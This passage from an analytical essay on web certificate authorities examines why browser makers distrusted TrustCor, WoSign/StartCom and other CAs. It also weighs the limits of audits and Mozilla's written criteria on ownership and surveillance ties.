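Dimitris Zacharopoulos, who had worked with TrustCor's staff in the CA/Browser Forum, defended the company. He praised one staff member for pushing for stricter network security and noted that TrustCor had handled its four recorded incidents as the community expected. This is evidence of competence, but a well-run CA could still have an unsuitable owner.

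### The decision of 30 November

On 22 November, Wilson postponed the deadline by eight days without setting a cut-off. Mozilla (2022) then announced that it would reject TrustCor certificates dated after 30 November, for both websites and email, and remove the three roots once the existing website certificates had expired. This was the third of Wilson's four outcomes. No other CA could restore trust in TrustCor by signing its roots. TrustCor could still work under another CA, but only if that CA issued the certificates and checked who controlled each domain or email address. Mozilla had offered DigitalTrust a similar arrangement.

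Wilson based the decision on statements that she said nobody had disputed. Measurement Systems had distributed malware. It had shared officers with TrustCor until at least 2021, and a document that McPherson sent privately to Mozilla confirmed this. Abramowitz had been an officer of the companies that owned both. McPherson ran both the CA and MsgSafe from day to day, and a test version of MsgSafe had contained the kit. Wilson said there was no evidence of misissued certificates, but she concluded that it was unacceptable for a CA to be "closely tied, through ownership and operation" to a distributor of malware.

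"Undisputed" slightly overstated the agreement. McPherson had insisted throughout that the CA and MsgSafe operated separately, and that a shareholder was not the same as an owner. Wilson also wrote that TrustCor's contractor had had access to the kit's source code, but Egelman had found a readable copy of the finished program, not the source code. The most important facts, the shared officers and the kit in the app, were not in doubt.

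Mozilla also weighed the benefits of keeping TrustCor, which it had not done with DarkMatter. TrustCor's statement of its value relied heavily on MsgSafe, but Mozilla saw little value in MsgSafe because it had contained malware and misdescribed its encryption. Several participants had added that TrustCor seemed to issue website certificates mainly for a single service provider, so removing it would affect few people.

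### Microsoft, Google and Apple

Microsoft, which had been the most lenient of the four with CNNIC in 2015, acted first this time. In an update on 29 November, its *November 2022 Deployment Notice* (2022) set a cut-off date for all three roots. McPherson complained that Microsoft had not warned her and that the date appeared to be 1 November, which would break the certificates that more than 1,200 customers had bought that month. Microsoft's *February 2023 Deployment Notice* (2023) then announced that Windows would no longer accept the roots for websites at all.

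On 15 December, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting any TrustCor certificate, old or new, from version 111, due around 7 March 2023. Websites had about twelve weeks to replace their certificates. Unlike Mozilla's cut-off, Google's would leave TrustCor unable to issue any certificate that the browser accepted.

Apple rejected TrustCor certificates issued from 1 December 2022 but continued to accept older ones. According to its *Information about distrusting TrustCor Systems Certification Authorities*, Apple expected to remove the roots fully in 2024. Certifi, a list of trusted roots widely used by Python programs, also dropped TrustCor in its release of 7 December, according to an advisory on GitHub.

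Mozilla, Google and Apple gave different reasons for their similar decisions to stop trusting TrustCor. Mozilla cited TrustCor's ties to a malware distributor. Google said it had lost confidence in TrustCor because the discussion had not shown why it should keep trusting the company. Apple mentioned only "issues related to its audits". Google had asked about the audits on 9 November, after finding that TrustCor's auditor examined no other public CA.

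### The ties and the answers

Many participants in the discussion cared more about TrustCor's answers than about its ties. Valsorda wrote that, apart from the possible link to spyware, the original concerns had not seemed to him like grounds for distrust. He lost confidence in TrustCor after a series of replies that he found combative, condescending and vaguely threatening. Cynthia Revström felt the same. Watson Ladd had asked for a list of owners and the transactions that had changed the ownership, and thought that any company should be able to remember what had happened to it the year before. When Reardon asked in which countries TrustCor was a legal entity, McPherson named Panama and said that the rest was too complicated, and partly too confidential, to explain in public.

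Evasive answers are weak evidence of a hidden tie, because an innocent company may give them too. TrustCor had a small staff, a founder who had recently died and lawyers who warned it against saying much. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of CAs with a hidden tie would answer evasively, and 30% of those without one. A root program that had put the chance of a hidden tie at 10% should then raise it to 25%. That is a real increase, but it would not settle the matter without the records.

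The answers also mattered because they contained admissions. McPherson confirmed the shared investors, Abramowitz's signature, the purchase of DecoyMail and the kit in the app. Wilson wrote that TrustCor's responses had further substantiated Mozilla's concerns, and she did not mention their tone. The ties therefore probably decided the case for Mozilla, and a politer company with the same history might well have lost its place too. The answers seem to have counted for more with Google, which said that it expects CAs to be candid and that the discussion had not justified keeping TrustCor.

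TrustCor might still have avoided removal by giving a complete, documented account. If it had published its shareholder list, the papers transferring the company to its employees and the exclusion agreement, Mozilla would have had to decide whether a tie that had ended in 2021 still justified removing it. TrustCor did not publish them, saying that the legal work was unfinished and that it could not yet show the records.

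### Who gave the orders

Company registers list officers but don't show who directs them. The Panamanian filings could be consistent with investors who never interfered, a front for Packet Forensics, or an arrangement in which only Abramowitz knew about both companies. Wilson left some possible links unresolved, such as a business directory's listing of Abramowitz's son Ryan, another TrustCor co-founder, as head of Measurement Systems.

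Registers also go out of date. University of Calgary's *UCalgary research raises questions about internet security* (2022) notes that TrustCor's website still listed its two original founders as its leaders, though one had died and the other had left in 2019. The public records therefore couldn't confirm that the employees now owned the company or show that the old investors still had any influence. Egelman added that TrustCor seemed to use the same Phoenix data centre as Vostrom. McPherson replied that it was a large commercial site that other CAs also used. Sharing it is almost no evidence of a connection between the two companies.

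The method also depends on owners being careless. The researchers found Vostrom because Measurement Systems had once left its domain record public, before later hiding it. An owner who used a different agent for each company would have left them much less to find, a danger Hardeman had warned of in 2019.

Near the end of the discussion, Egelman suggested, only as a possibility, that McPherson herself was a victim. He wrote that anyone who had copied TrustCor's private keys when the company was founded could have kept making false certificates after handing the company to its employees. McPherson called this outlandish and said she had watched the installation of the equipment that held the keys and could vouch for their safe handling. No public record could show who was right. If Egelman was right, even proof that the old owners had left would not have protected anyone, because a copied key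 works for as long as browsers trust the root.

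## What audits and ownership disclosures can reveal

TrustCor's auditor was supposed to check how the company guarded its signing keys, so the auditor could ask for records that Reardon and Egelman never saw. CNNIC and DarkMatter had auditors too. But no auditor uncovered the facts that led browser makers to reject these three CAs, and most of those facts were outside the scope of a CA audit.

### What an auditor checks

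CPA Canada's *WebTrust Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities* (2019) has seven parts, which cover the practices a CA publishes, how it manages those practices, the security of its premises and systems, its own keys, its customers' keys, the certificates it issues, and its dealings with intermediate CAs. ETSI audits cover similar ground under European standards.

A CA creates a root key in a ceremony that follows a written script. Staff generate the key, back it up and shut the system down, then participants and witnesses sign to confirm that everyone followed the script. Mozilla accepts a new root only with a report from an auditor who witnessed the ceremony. That report is probably the best answer to Egelman's worry that someone had copied TrustCor's keys at the start, provided the witness is reliable. For the rest of the year, auditors typically inspect records, question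 staff, repeat some checks and look at samples. These methods can easily miss a single bad intermediate certificate, as CNNIC's numbers showed.

A CA's management writes a statement about its own controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether that statement is fair. The auditor does not certify that the CA is safe. In its *Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2019), TrustCor's auditor, Princeton Audit Group, approved management's statement but warned that controls may fail to prevent fraud and that its conclusions might not hold in later periods. The auditor of ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, described its task in much the same way in the *ISRG 2023 WebTrust for CAs SSL Baseline Report* (2023).

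The only fault listed in TrustCor's audit report was that five certificates had 63 random bits instead of 64, the same mistake Bonnell had found at DarkMatter. The auditor knew about it because TrustCor had disclosed it. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a list of one CA's failings, states that CAs are responsible for disclosing problems to their auditors, and that auditors are not responsible for discovering them.

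The CA also chooses and pays the auditor. Mozilla requires auditors to be independent and qualified, and if it finds an audit inadequate, it can demand a new one from another firm at the CA's expense. But an auditor that displeases its client may lose next year's work. Watson Ladd had suggested making CAs change auditors regularly, and Reardon (2022) supported the idea in *concerns about Princeton Audit Group's auditing status*.

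None of the seven parts of the WebTrust criteria is about who owns the CA, and an auditor cannot test intent. An auditor can confirm from a log that two people were present when someone used a root key, but not whether both would obey an improper order from their employer. TrustCor's management conceded in its statement that people can override controls, as an owner does by ordering a false certificate. If loyal and disloyal CAs pass their audits equally often, a root program cannot infer loyalty from a pass. Rescorla describes audits as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a pass does still show a basic level of competence.

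### Three audit records

| CA | Audit record | Why browser makers rejected it | Why the audits did not reveal this |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | An audit in 2014, with the next planned for April 2015 | It gave an unconstrained intermediate to an outside company | The intermediate fell between two audits |
| DarkMatter | Passed WebTrust audits in October 2017 and October 2018 | Reporters found that it had hacked phones for the UAE government | The hacking was in another part of the business |
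| TrustCor | Ten WebTrust reports from 2018 to 2021 | It had shared officers with a malware distributor, whose kit was in MsgSafe | The audits covered the CA's operations, not its shareholders or MsgSafe |

DarkMatter is the clearest example of what an audit can leave out. According to DigitalTrust's slides on its takeover of the business, DarkMatter set up its certificate unit in 2016 after winning the contract to run the UAE's national certificate system. The audits dealt only with the unit's controls, which were good, and not with the government contract.

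TrustCor's reports did contain a reason for doubt. The confusion over its location appears in a single 2019 document, where the auditor's opinion covers operations in Toronto but management's statement places the data centres in Phoenix. The auditor signed on 15 November, the last day of the audit period. Mozilla's policy now requires audit reports to state which locations the auditor did and did not cover. Under Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements*, these include data centres and any site that holds a CA's private key.

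Reardon also found that New Jersey listed the audit firm's accounting licence as inactive from 30 June 2021, though the firm provided audits for TrustCor that November. McPherson replied that WebTrust would not have put its seal on the reports if it had doubted the auditor. WebTrust told Reardon that its licensing rules were not public, so he couldn't establish whether the firm had needed an active accounting licence. A careful reader might have questioned TrustCor's audits on these grounds, but would have learned nothing about its owners.

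### The hidden purchase of StartCom

Root programs mostly rely on CAs to report changes of ownership. In November 2015, the Chinese CA WoSign bought the Israeli CA StartCom without telling Mozilla.

One technical clue came in July 2016, when a researcher changed a single value in a request to StartCom's automatic service and received a certificate signed by WoSign. The next month, GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of its domains without permission. *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016) recounts how this led to a public investigation by Google, Mozilla and outside researchers.

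Markham (2016), in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, traced the purchase through company registers in Israel, Britain and Hong Kong. Two companies named StartCom CA Ltd appeared in August 2015, one in Britain and one in Hong Kong. WoSign owned the Hong Kong company, which was the only shareholder of the British one. Because the two shared a name, the British company seemed to own itself. Around 1 November, the Israeli company's fifteen shareholders transferred all their shares to the British company, and Wang became the Israeli company's sole director. Anyone could look this up, sometimes for a fee, and Markham stressed that none of it was confidential or illegal.

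Mozilla had asked about the relationship in February 2016 and pointed both companies to its rule on changes of ownership. Wang answered that there was no "Change in legal ownership". Eddy Nigg, who ran StartCom's operations, said that StartCom was working as usual in Israel and had a long-standing business relationship with WoSign. On 2 September, Wang still described the companies as independent. A week later, within half an hour of Markham's post, Wang said that the transaction was not finished. WoSign then announced "an equity investment", but a Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirmed for Mozilla that the sale had been complete since 1 November 2015. StartCom had also threatened legal action against a former employee who tried to publicise the connection.

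The registers established who owned StartCom. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* examines its certificates for evidence of who ran it. StartCom closed its website for an upgrade on 18 December 2015 and reopened it four days later. Its serial numbers then became as long as WoSign's and, like WoSign's, always began with a hexadecimal digit from 1 to 6. If the fifteen nonzero hexadecimal digits had been equally likely, the chance of this happening in just ten certificates would have been about 1 in 9,500. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

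The investigators also found evidence that WoSign had backdated certificates, which was worse than hiding a sale. From 1 January 2016, CAs could no longer issue certificates using SHA-1, an outdated hash algorithm, and browsers rejected any dated from then on. WoSign had dated 62 of its SHA-1 certificates 20 December 2015, a Sunday, at times spread across all 24 hours. Six of them contained CT timestamps from 10 to 28 days after that date. WoSign blamed a software bug for those six and defended nearly all the others.

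A StartCom certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company, had the same December date, a day when StartCom's website was closed. It first appeared in the logs in June 2016, one day after Tyro's old certificate expired. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had backdated the certificate using WoSign's system and that the two CAs should face the same penalty.

WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young in Hong Kong, had not reported a flaw that let applicants add any domain to a certificate after passing the checks for another. Wang said the flaw was too technical for most auditors to find. But Mozilla thought the auditor had also missed simpler faults, including software that appeared to be almost five years out of date. Mozilla held CAs responsible for disclosing problems, but it evidently expected auditors to find some too.

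Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (October 2016) announced that Mozilla would reject certificates from either CA dated after 21 October, remove their roots later and stop accepting the Hong Kong firm's audits. Both CAs could reapply with new roots. WoSign had suggested that it be limited to the Chinese market, but Mozilla did not think its users in China needed a less trustworthy CA than users elsewhere. Apple and Google also withdrew trust. Chrome still accepted some older certificates for a while, but Google planned to phase those out too.

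### Why concealment counts as evidence

Mozilla might well have accepted the purchase if WoSign had disclosed it. Markham pointed out that companies had bought and sold CAs before. But Mozilla said it based its decision on the "levels of deception," and Whalley wrote that the managers had actively tried to mislead browser makers.

Lying about a purchase suggests that the buyer expected trouble, though not necessarily over spying. Mozilla never learned why WoSign hid its purchase of StartCom. WoSign may have feared that customers would leave a Chinese-owned StartCom, only months after browser makers had stopped accepting CNNIC's new certificates. The denials are strong evidence that the managers would deceive a root program, but much weaker evidence about whom they served. The willingness to deceive was enough for Mozilla, which relies on CAs to tell it about their own mistakes. Mozilla also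 cited the backdating, so the case can't show what penalty concealment alone would bring.

Punishing concealment also gives buyers a reason to be open, but it works better on buyers whom Mozilla would approve. They gain little by hiding a purchase, and they risk losing the CA's value if someone discovers it and the CA is removed. A buyer whom Mozilla would certainly refuse loses all of that value by disclosing, but by hiding loses it only if the CA is found out and removed. Unless discovery is certain, the threat of removal will not persuade such a buyer to come forward. Hardeman gave this warning about DarkMatter, and it means that a disclosure rule needs people who check the registers.

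### Notice before a sale

Version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*. The rule that Markham quoted in 2016 required CAs to notify Mozilla "when" ownership changed, so Wang could argue that the deal was unfinished. The current rule requires notice before the ownership or control of a CA's certificates or operations changes, and before another organisation obtains an unconstrained intermediate, as MCS did from CNNIC. A CA that is in doubt should notify Mozilla, which normally keeps commercially sensitive details confidential. The rule's scope depends on how Mozilla defines control.

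Since trust does not pass to a buyer automatically, Mozilla evaluates under section 8.1 whether the deal adds risk to the CA's "continued compliance". It considers whether the buyer has experience of running public CAs and how far the audited systems, controls and staff will stay in place. It may also weigh:

- changes in ownership, governance, trusted roles or the oversight of compliance
- any move of systems, staff or keys
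- changes to how the CA checks applicants and issues certificates
- the continuity of audits, and anything else that affects the CA's trustworthiness.

If the deal adds risk, Mozilla must hold a public discussion, and it may hold one about any other deal. Afterwards it can keep the roots, remove them or set conditions. If the deal prevents Mozilla from completing its evaluation or leaves concerns unresolved, the CA must stop issuing certificates until Mozilla is satisfied.

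The halt means that a CA loses sales if it delays. TrustCor was still selling certificates in November 2022 while McPherson explained that the legal work on its ownership was unfinished. If a CA transferred itself to its employees today, as she said TrustCor had done in 2021, it would have to notify Mozilla first, and an incomplete explanation could stop its sales. But section 8.1 applies only to changes. The Panamanian holding companies were behind TrustCor by 2013, before it created its roots in 2016, so they would not have triggered the rule.

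### A buyer with surveillance interests

Section 8.1 also contains a presumption in the buyer's favour. Buying a CA as a going concern, without material changes to its operations, governance or issuing practices, does not "by itself" indicate new risk. Ben Wilson, who manages the policy's revision at Mozilla, proposed this wording in April 2026. He explained in *MRSP 3.1* (Wilson, 2026) that the section should provide for public comment on deals that might meaningfully affect risk without requiring it for every sale.

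Suppose an intelligence contractor buys a small CA and keeps its staff, data centre, practice statement and auditor. WoSign's purchase of StartCom would have failed this test, because StartCom got a new director and moved to new systems within weeks. The contractor changes only the owner, and doesn't need to change anything else until it wants a false certificate. Its inexperience with CAs would count against it, but it could answer that the CA's experienced staff were staying. If Mozilla applied the presumption, it would not have to hold a public discussion. That would remove a good chance to learn about the buyer, since the evidence against DarkMatter and TrustCor came from reporters and outside researchers.

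Mozilla could avoid this result by deciding that an owner who can appoint directors has changed the CA's governance, in which case the presumption would not apply. It could also choose to call a discussion. But the policy requires neither, and it measures risk by the CA's future compliance. A patient buyer would do well by that measure. The presumption would be safer if it applied only after Mozilla had identified the ultimate owners and their other businesses.

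Some presumption of this kind is still reasonable. Most buyers presumably want a CA for its income, and keeping experienced staff protects users because employees may notice an improper order and refuse it. Easy approval also gives harmless buyers little reason to hide a purchase, so a buyer who does hide one looks more suspicious.

### Detailed Controls Reports

Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) explains that ordinary audit reports give the auditor's conclusion but little of the work behind it. For audit periods from July 2027, CAs trusted for websites will also need a Detailed Controls Report, which is meant to show that work. It must also describe the CA's systems and their boundaries and match controls to the rules they serve. Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Guidance* recommends recording who performs each control, how often, and what evidence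 it leaves.

Many ETSI auditors already produce similar reports, according to Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Frequently Asked Questions*, and CPA Canada's *Principles and criteria and practitioner guidance* lists a model for WebTrust auditors. Ben Wilson put the idea forward in a separate message (Wilson, 2026, *MRSP 3.1*). Aaron Gable replied that it might substantially increase CAs' audit costs, though he expected the industry to benefit from more detailed audits.

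Mozilla expects to read the reports only when it has a reason, such as an incident or an application. It will normally send its questions to the CA, because the CA remains the auditor's client.

Such a report would have been more likely to reveal CNNIC's fault than those of the other two CAs. An auditor who described CNNIC's controls in detail might have noted that it had no procedure or name constraints for outside intermediates, but Mozilla would have had to request the report and notice this before March 2015. An outside operator like MCS would now generally need its own report, though a 15-day intermediate could expire long before an annual report was due.

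A report on DarkMatter might have described how its CA relied on other parts of the company for protection, which Mozilla learned from Rea in 2019. It would not have covered the hacking of phones. TrustCor's auditor would have had to explain what was in Toronto, what was in Phoenix and what it had tested in each. Those details might have exposed a poor audit years earlier, but not the shared officers or the kit in MsgSafe, because the report does not have to cover ownership or a CA's other products.

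The reports would have been more useful against WoSign. An accurate description of StartCom's systems after December 2015 would have shown that it was using WoSign's infrastructure or a copy of it. That would have contradicted the claim that the two companies were independent. Wang would have had to mislead StartCom's auditor as well as Mozilla to keep the purchase hidden.

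## The written criteria and whether they are applied evenly

After the TrustCor affair, Mozilla wrote down which ties and conduct should disqualify a CA. On 31 January 2023, Kathleen Wilson asked Mozilla's mailing list to comment on a page that she hoped would make hard decisions "more deterministic" (Wilson, 2023, *DRAFT*). She revised it several times and put it into use on 13 March. The page helps to test the complaint that browser makers punished some CAs for things they overlooked in others. Gutmann had made this complaint about the treatment of CNNIC, DigitalTrust about its own treatment, and McPherson about TrustCor's.

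### Three tiers

Mozilla's *Root Inclusion Considerations* has three tiers. "Unacceptable behavior" should lead Mozilla to refuse an applicant, and to remove a current CA or give it a distrust-after date. The first item in this tier applies when there is a "reasonable suspicion" that a CA's ownership or operation ties it closely to a company that does any of the following:

- distributes malware or spyware
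- intercepts traffic, or collects private information and passes it on, without permission or in a way that endangers people's privacy or devices
- secretly obtains private information for personal, economic, political or military advantage.

A CA also falls into this tier if it appears to have broken the rules on purpose, hidden the extent of a problem or made recklessly misleading claims about its work, or if it keeps misissuing certificates.

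"Concerning behavior" counts only when several of seven items apply to the same CA. Mozilla may then refuse an applicant, but if the CA is already in the root store, Mozilla should weigh the risk against the CA's value. "Warning signs" apply only to applicants and include slow answers to Mozilla's questions, gaps between audits, and bad behaviour in the discussion forum. Mozilla will refuse applicants that don't correct them.

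Mozilla does not define reasonable suspicion. In American law, police need it to stop somebody briefly, but need more for an arrest. Whatever Mozilla means exactly, its standard is much lower than the "specific, concrete evidence" that Nightingale wanted from CNNIC's accusers in 2010. Mozilla also loosened its test for the ties themselves. It removed TrustCor for ties through ownership "and" operation, but either is now enough.

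The first item covers ties to "a company", so it does not clearly apply to a CA that belongs to a government with its own spy agencies. The wording may be deliberate, since Mozilla might otherwise have to remove nearly every government CA.

### Owners, funders and countries

Under the written criteria, it is concerning if a CA's representatives are not fully open about where the CA is legally based and who controls it. Mozilla defines someone as controlling a company if they can direct its management, staff, finances or plans; control the election of most of its directors; or vote the share of stock that local law requires for control, "but in no case less than 10%".

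The share test uses the threshold in local law, but Mozilla requires at least 10% even if the law sets a lower figure. An investor with 15% does not meet the test if local law sets the threshold at 25%. An investor with only 3% would still have control if they could direct the staff. This largely answers Hardeman's point about fund managers with small stakes in many CAs. But Mozilla uses the definition only for this item and does not say what "closely tied" means in the first tier, where the consequences are worse.

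Another item applies if a CA's owner or funder is "an individual or government organization" known to own or fund a vendor whose software others have used for surveillance or espionage. Read naturally, this excludes private investment firms, although they are just as able to own both a CA and such a vendor.

The shell-company item covers a CA that uses "a shell company, an acquisition, or other misdirection" to draw attention away from its relationship with another organisation or a government. WoSign's purchase of StartCom would probably qualify. Mozilla can apply this item only after someone has found the relationship, so it does little against the well-hidden buyer Hardeman had warned about.

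The country item applies to a CA with a "physical, monetary, or business nexus" to the government of a country that scores below 50 out of 100 on either of two indexes, one for internet freedom and one for perceived corruption. Cristian Garabet of the Romanian CA certSIGN asked whether this covered any company with a branch in such a country, since the big technology companies all have branches in Romania. Wilson adopted Garabet's proposal to make an exception for CAs that can show they have anti-corruption controls, such as certification under ISO 37001, an anti-bribery standard.

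The exception makes sense for the corruption score but not for the internet freedom score. A CA with excellent controls against bribery can still have to obey a government that censors and spies on its citizens. Neither index measures spying on foreigners, and a country that is free and honest at home can still run a large foreign intelligence service, as the United States does.

### What counts as surveillance

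Wilson's first draft simply named "network surveillance" and "cyber espionage". Kurt Seifried, who took part in the discussion, pointed out that many security companies monitor their customers' networks at the customers' request. Verisign, once a large CA, had bought iDefense, a company that spied on criminals in online forums. Roman Fischer, another participant, thought Mozilla should allow companies to gather threat intelligence, but not to intercept or alter traffic.

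Filippo Valsorda, who had tested MsgSafe's encryption, argued that people with different values will never agree on whom it is acceptable to watch, since some approve of surveilling the targets of the police and others approve of surveilling the police. Because everyone on the web has to rely on the same CAs, he considered being a CA incompatible with "any kind of monitoring or surveillance of people", however useful to society.

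Valsorda's rule would be easy to apply, and Mozilla would not have to decide which governments and police forces deserve help. But it would exclude many companies and, read strictly, every government that has a police force. Seifried noted, for example, that Atos, whose CA was already in Mozilla's store, also monitored the dark web on behalf of clients and sold software that watches for data leaving a company's network.

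Wilson chose a narrower test based on permission and harm. A company that inspects traffic on its own network at least has its own permission, though its employees may not have given theirs. The test makes no exception for court-ordered interception, so a company that intercepts traffic for the police could still meet the first item. Wilson's test is close to Valsorda's view on the most important point, because the people under surveillance have not agreed to it in either case.

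Seifried also got Wilson to write that a CA "appears to have" lied or broken the rules, so that Mozilla would not have to prove intent. He later worried that penalising a CA for failing to disclose the full extent of a problem might discourage it from investigating the problem fully.

### Contracts with an American company

Mozilla's first tier also includes CAs in regions that American export rules bar from using the Common CA Database, and CAs that cannot contract with a US-based company. John Han asked whether this let the US government decide which CAs could be in Mozilla's store. Seifried thought it did for companies under American sanctions. Han suggested adding "or EU-based" for neutrality, but Seifried replied that the database's main users were all American and that a neutral rule would also have to include Africa, Asia and South America.

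Han was right about the effect. The US government can make a CA ineligible without any evidence that the CA is disloyal. Mozilla can reply that it has to obey American law regardless of its criteria, and that stating the limit openly is better than hiding it. But listing a CA's location under unacceptable behaviour is misleading.

### Keller's list

Steve Keller compared the draft with the CAs already in Mozilla's store and found twenty that met at least one concerning item. Twelve were from countries with low scores: four from mainland China, two each from Turkey and Hungary, and one each from Hong Kong, India, Romania and Tunisia. The other eight were included only because their auditors had not audited any other CA in the store. Keller asked how much concerning behaviour it would take for Mozilla to remove a CA.

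His list has some faults. He gave a Turkish government CA the same two scores as the Chinese CAs but scored another Turkish CA differently, and he gave no figures for Hong Kong. He also counted CAs by country, while the item requires a link to that country's government. But his question was good, because a rule that applies to twenty current CAs could give Mozilla a pretext for removing any it disliked.

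Wilson replied that the items were a concern only when several applied, and that Mozilla would then look more closely at the CA. Low scores on both indexes count as one item, so nine of the twelve CAs matched one item and three matched two. She asked whether the scores were useful at all, or only for CAs close to a government. She later rewrote the auditor item so that it applies only if the audit team is also inexperienced.

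Under her reply, Mozilla cannot remove CAs solely because of where they are located. The decisions still require judgment, because Mozilla has not said how many items count as "several" or how much weight each one carries.

### What the other root programs publish

Google uses its broader test of whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds its risk. It now says that a CA shows its value mainly by issuing certificates that websites install and Chrome relies on. That favours CAs already in the store, since newcomers have few certificates in use. Google also publishes examples of reasons for rejecting an application, but does not treat the list as complete.

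In slides on its root program, Apple (2026) said it favours applicants that limit their number of roots and whose practice statements measurably meet its requirements. Both preferences concern how a CA is organised rather than who owns it. Apple also planned to require its approval before a CA signs an intermediate for an outside operator, a rule that would have applied to CNNIC's arrangement with MCS. Apple asks what "broad value and benefits" a CA provides to Apple, according to IdenTrust (2025), a CA that published its answer.

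Microsoft's *Program Requirements* allow government CAs to issue website certificates only for top-level domains that their government controls. This limit applies only if the government chooses its own form of audit. A government CA that passes an ordinary WebTrust or ETSI audit counts as a commercial CA and is exempt. These audits don't test whose interests a CA serves, so a state that wanted to spy could escape the limit by paying for an audit and passing it.

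Mozilla considered limiting government CAs to their own countries' domains but never made this a general rule. *Government Certification Authorities*, an old Mozilla working draft, explains the difficulties. Mozilla could not settle on a definition of a government CA. A definition based on state ownership might leave out CNNIC, while one based on selling certificates to a government agency would probably include every CA in the store. Most government CAs also said they needed to issue certificates for .com addresses. HARICA, a Greek academic CA, was probably the first to accept limits voluntarily, but it still needed .org.

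The draft also contains a good argument for such limits. Whoever runs a country's domain registry can already obtain certificates for names under that domain by changing the records that other CAs check. A government therefore gains little new power from being allowed to certify its own domain, but it would gain a great deal from being allowed to certify .com. Domain limits can also be applied without judging the government's intentions. They would not protect citizens from their own government on local websites, but Mozilla doubted that it could do that anyway.

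### The criteria applied to the three CAs

Mozilla wrote its criteria after all three decisions. The table applies them to what people knew when each was made.

| Criterion | CNNIC, 2015 | DarkMatter, 2019 | TrustCor, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion of close ties to spyware, surveillance or espionage | Unclear: a state body administered it, and evidence of its part in attacks was weak | Met: reporters found that the company had hacked phones | Met: it had shared officers with Measurement Systems, whose kit was in MsgSafe |
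| Deliberate breach, concealment or misleading claims | Arguable: it knew the rules but relied on a contract | Arguable: it denied all offensive work | Arguable: it first denied sharing officers |
| Owner or funder also behind a surveillance vendor | Unclear | Probably met: Al Bannai controlled the CA and DarkMatter | Arguable: the common owners were holding companies |
| Shell company or other misdirection | No sign | Arguable: the CA moved to a sister company | Arguable: it had owners behind Panamanian companies |
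| Link to the government of a low-scoring country | Probably met | Probably met | No sign |
| Mail-drop address or inexperienced auditor | No sign | No sign | Partly met: its Toronto address seemed to be a UPS store |

TrustCor fits the criteria well, but it is a poor test of them because Wilson had just handled that case when she wrote the draft. DarkMatter is a better test. The first item would have been enough to refuse it, and Mozilla would not have needed much of the 2019 argument over whether it could act without a false certificate. The dispute would have been about whether the press reports justified a reasonable suspicion.

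CNNIC's case fits the criteria least well. Mozilla penalised CNNIC for giving an unconstrained intermediate certificate to an outsider with no documented practices, which fell mainly under the ordinary root policy. The criteria would have made more difference in 2010, when Edge doubted that spreading malware would disqualify the CA. Reasonable suspicion of doing so would probably be enough now.

### Symantec and Blue Coat

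In 2015, the American company Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, created an intermediate certificate for Blue Coat, which made equipment for inspecting encrypted traffic. According to Motherboard, the news caused alarm the next year because Blue Coat was known for selling surveillance equipment to authoritarian regimes. Gallagher (2021) reports that the Syrian government had used Blue Coat's technology to watch dissidents in 2011. Blue Coat said that others had diverted the equipment to Syria without its knowledge.

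In *Revoke/Untrust BlueCoat SSL certificates*, a user called primexx asked Mozilla to revoke the intermediate. Symantec answered that it had always held the private key and that Blue Coat could obtain certificates only for bluecoat.com, after the usual checks. The intermediate could not sign further intermediates. It had no name constraints because, Symantec said, they would have caused problems if the customer acquired new domains. Blue Coat told iTnews that it had never had access to the key.

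If Symantec's account was true, Blue Coat could not have used the intermediate to intercept anyone's traffic. MCS, by contrast, held the key to CNNIC's intermediate, kept it in a firewall and used it to make false certificates. The evidence in the two cases did differ, although Mozilla had to trust most of Symantec's account, as it had CNNIC's.

The mailing-list discussion *Should we block Blue Coat's 'test' intermediate CA?* (2016) was mostly calm. Eric Mill saw no reason to block the intermediate apart from the name on it. Nick Lamb warned that CAs would stop disclosing intermediates if disclosure got them "beaten up". He thought Disney was a better example of real risk because it had an unconstrained intermediate and had issued a certificate for a name with the dots missing, but he had seen nobody panic about it.

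Two weeks after the discussion began, news broke that Symantec would buy Blue Coat for $4.65 billion. Mill pointed out that Blue Coat would then possess the key, at least legally. Symantec promised to keep the two businesses separate and to publish its rules for doing so, but it had not yet written them. Kathleen Wilson closed the request to revoke the intermediate because she believed Mozilla had already removed the relevant roots for other reasons. She did not rule on the ties to Blue Coat.

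Under the 2023 criteria, Symantec's purchase of Blue Coat would have been more serious than the intermediate certificate, because it made a CA the owner of a company whose products intercept traffic. Mozilla would have had to decide whether Blue Coat was a surveillance company, given customers such as Syria, or a security company, given its ordinary corporate customers. Valsorda's rule would have disqualified Symantec without requiring that decision.

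Symantec did lose browsers' trust, but for faults in its own certificate business. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* describes a joint plan by several browser makers to withdraw trust in stages. Firefox was to reject Symantec's older certificates from May 2018, with a further step that October. Symantec's size won its customers more time but did not prevent the withdrawal.

### Francisco Partners, Comodo and NSO

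Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm, bought a majority of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in March 2014. Enterprise Times' *Comodo SA sold to Francisco Partners* (2017) reported that the firm had also bought the certificate business of Comodo, which the site called the market leader "by some distance". Böck pointed out at the time that Francisco Partners owned 70% of NSO, whose product Pegasus breaks into phones. The CA was later renamed Sectigo. NSO's founders bought their company back in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so Francisco Partners controlled both businesses for more than a year.

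There was good reason to worry about NSO at the time. Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, wrote in its *Open Letter to Francisco Partners* that it had high confidence that NSO's Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi activist in Canada. It thought the operator was probably linked to the Saudi government.

Comodo's roots nevertheless stayed in the browsers' stores. This is hard to reconcile with the decision on DarkMatter, in which Rescorla counted one sister company's misconduct against the other. Comodo's CA and NSO were also sister companies under one controlling owner, and the evidence against NSO was at least as strong as the evidence against DarkMatter.

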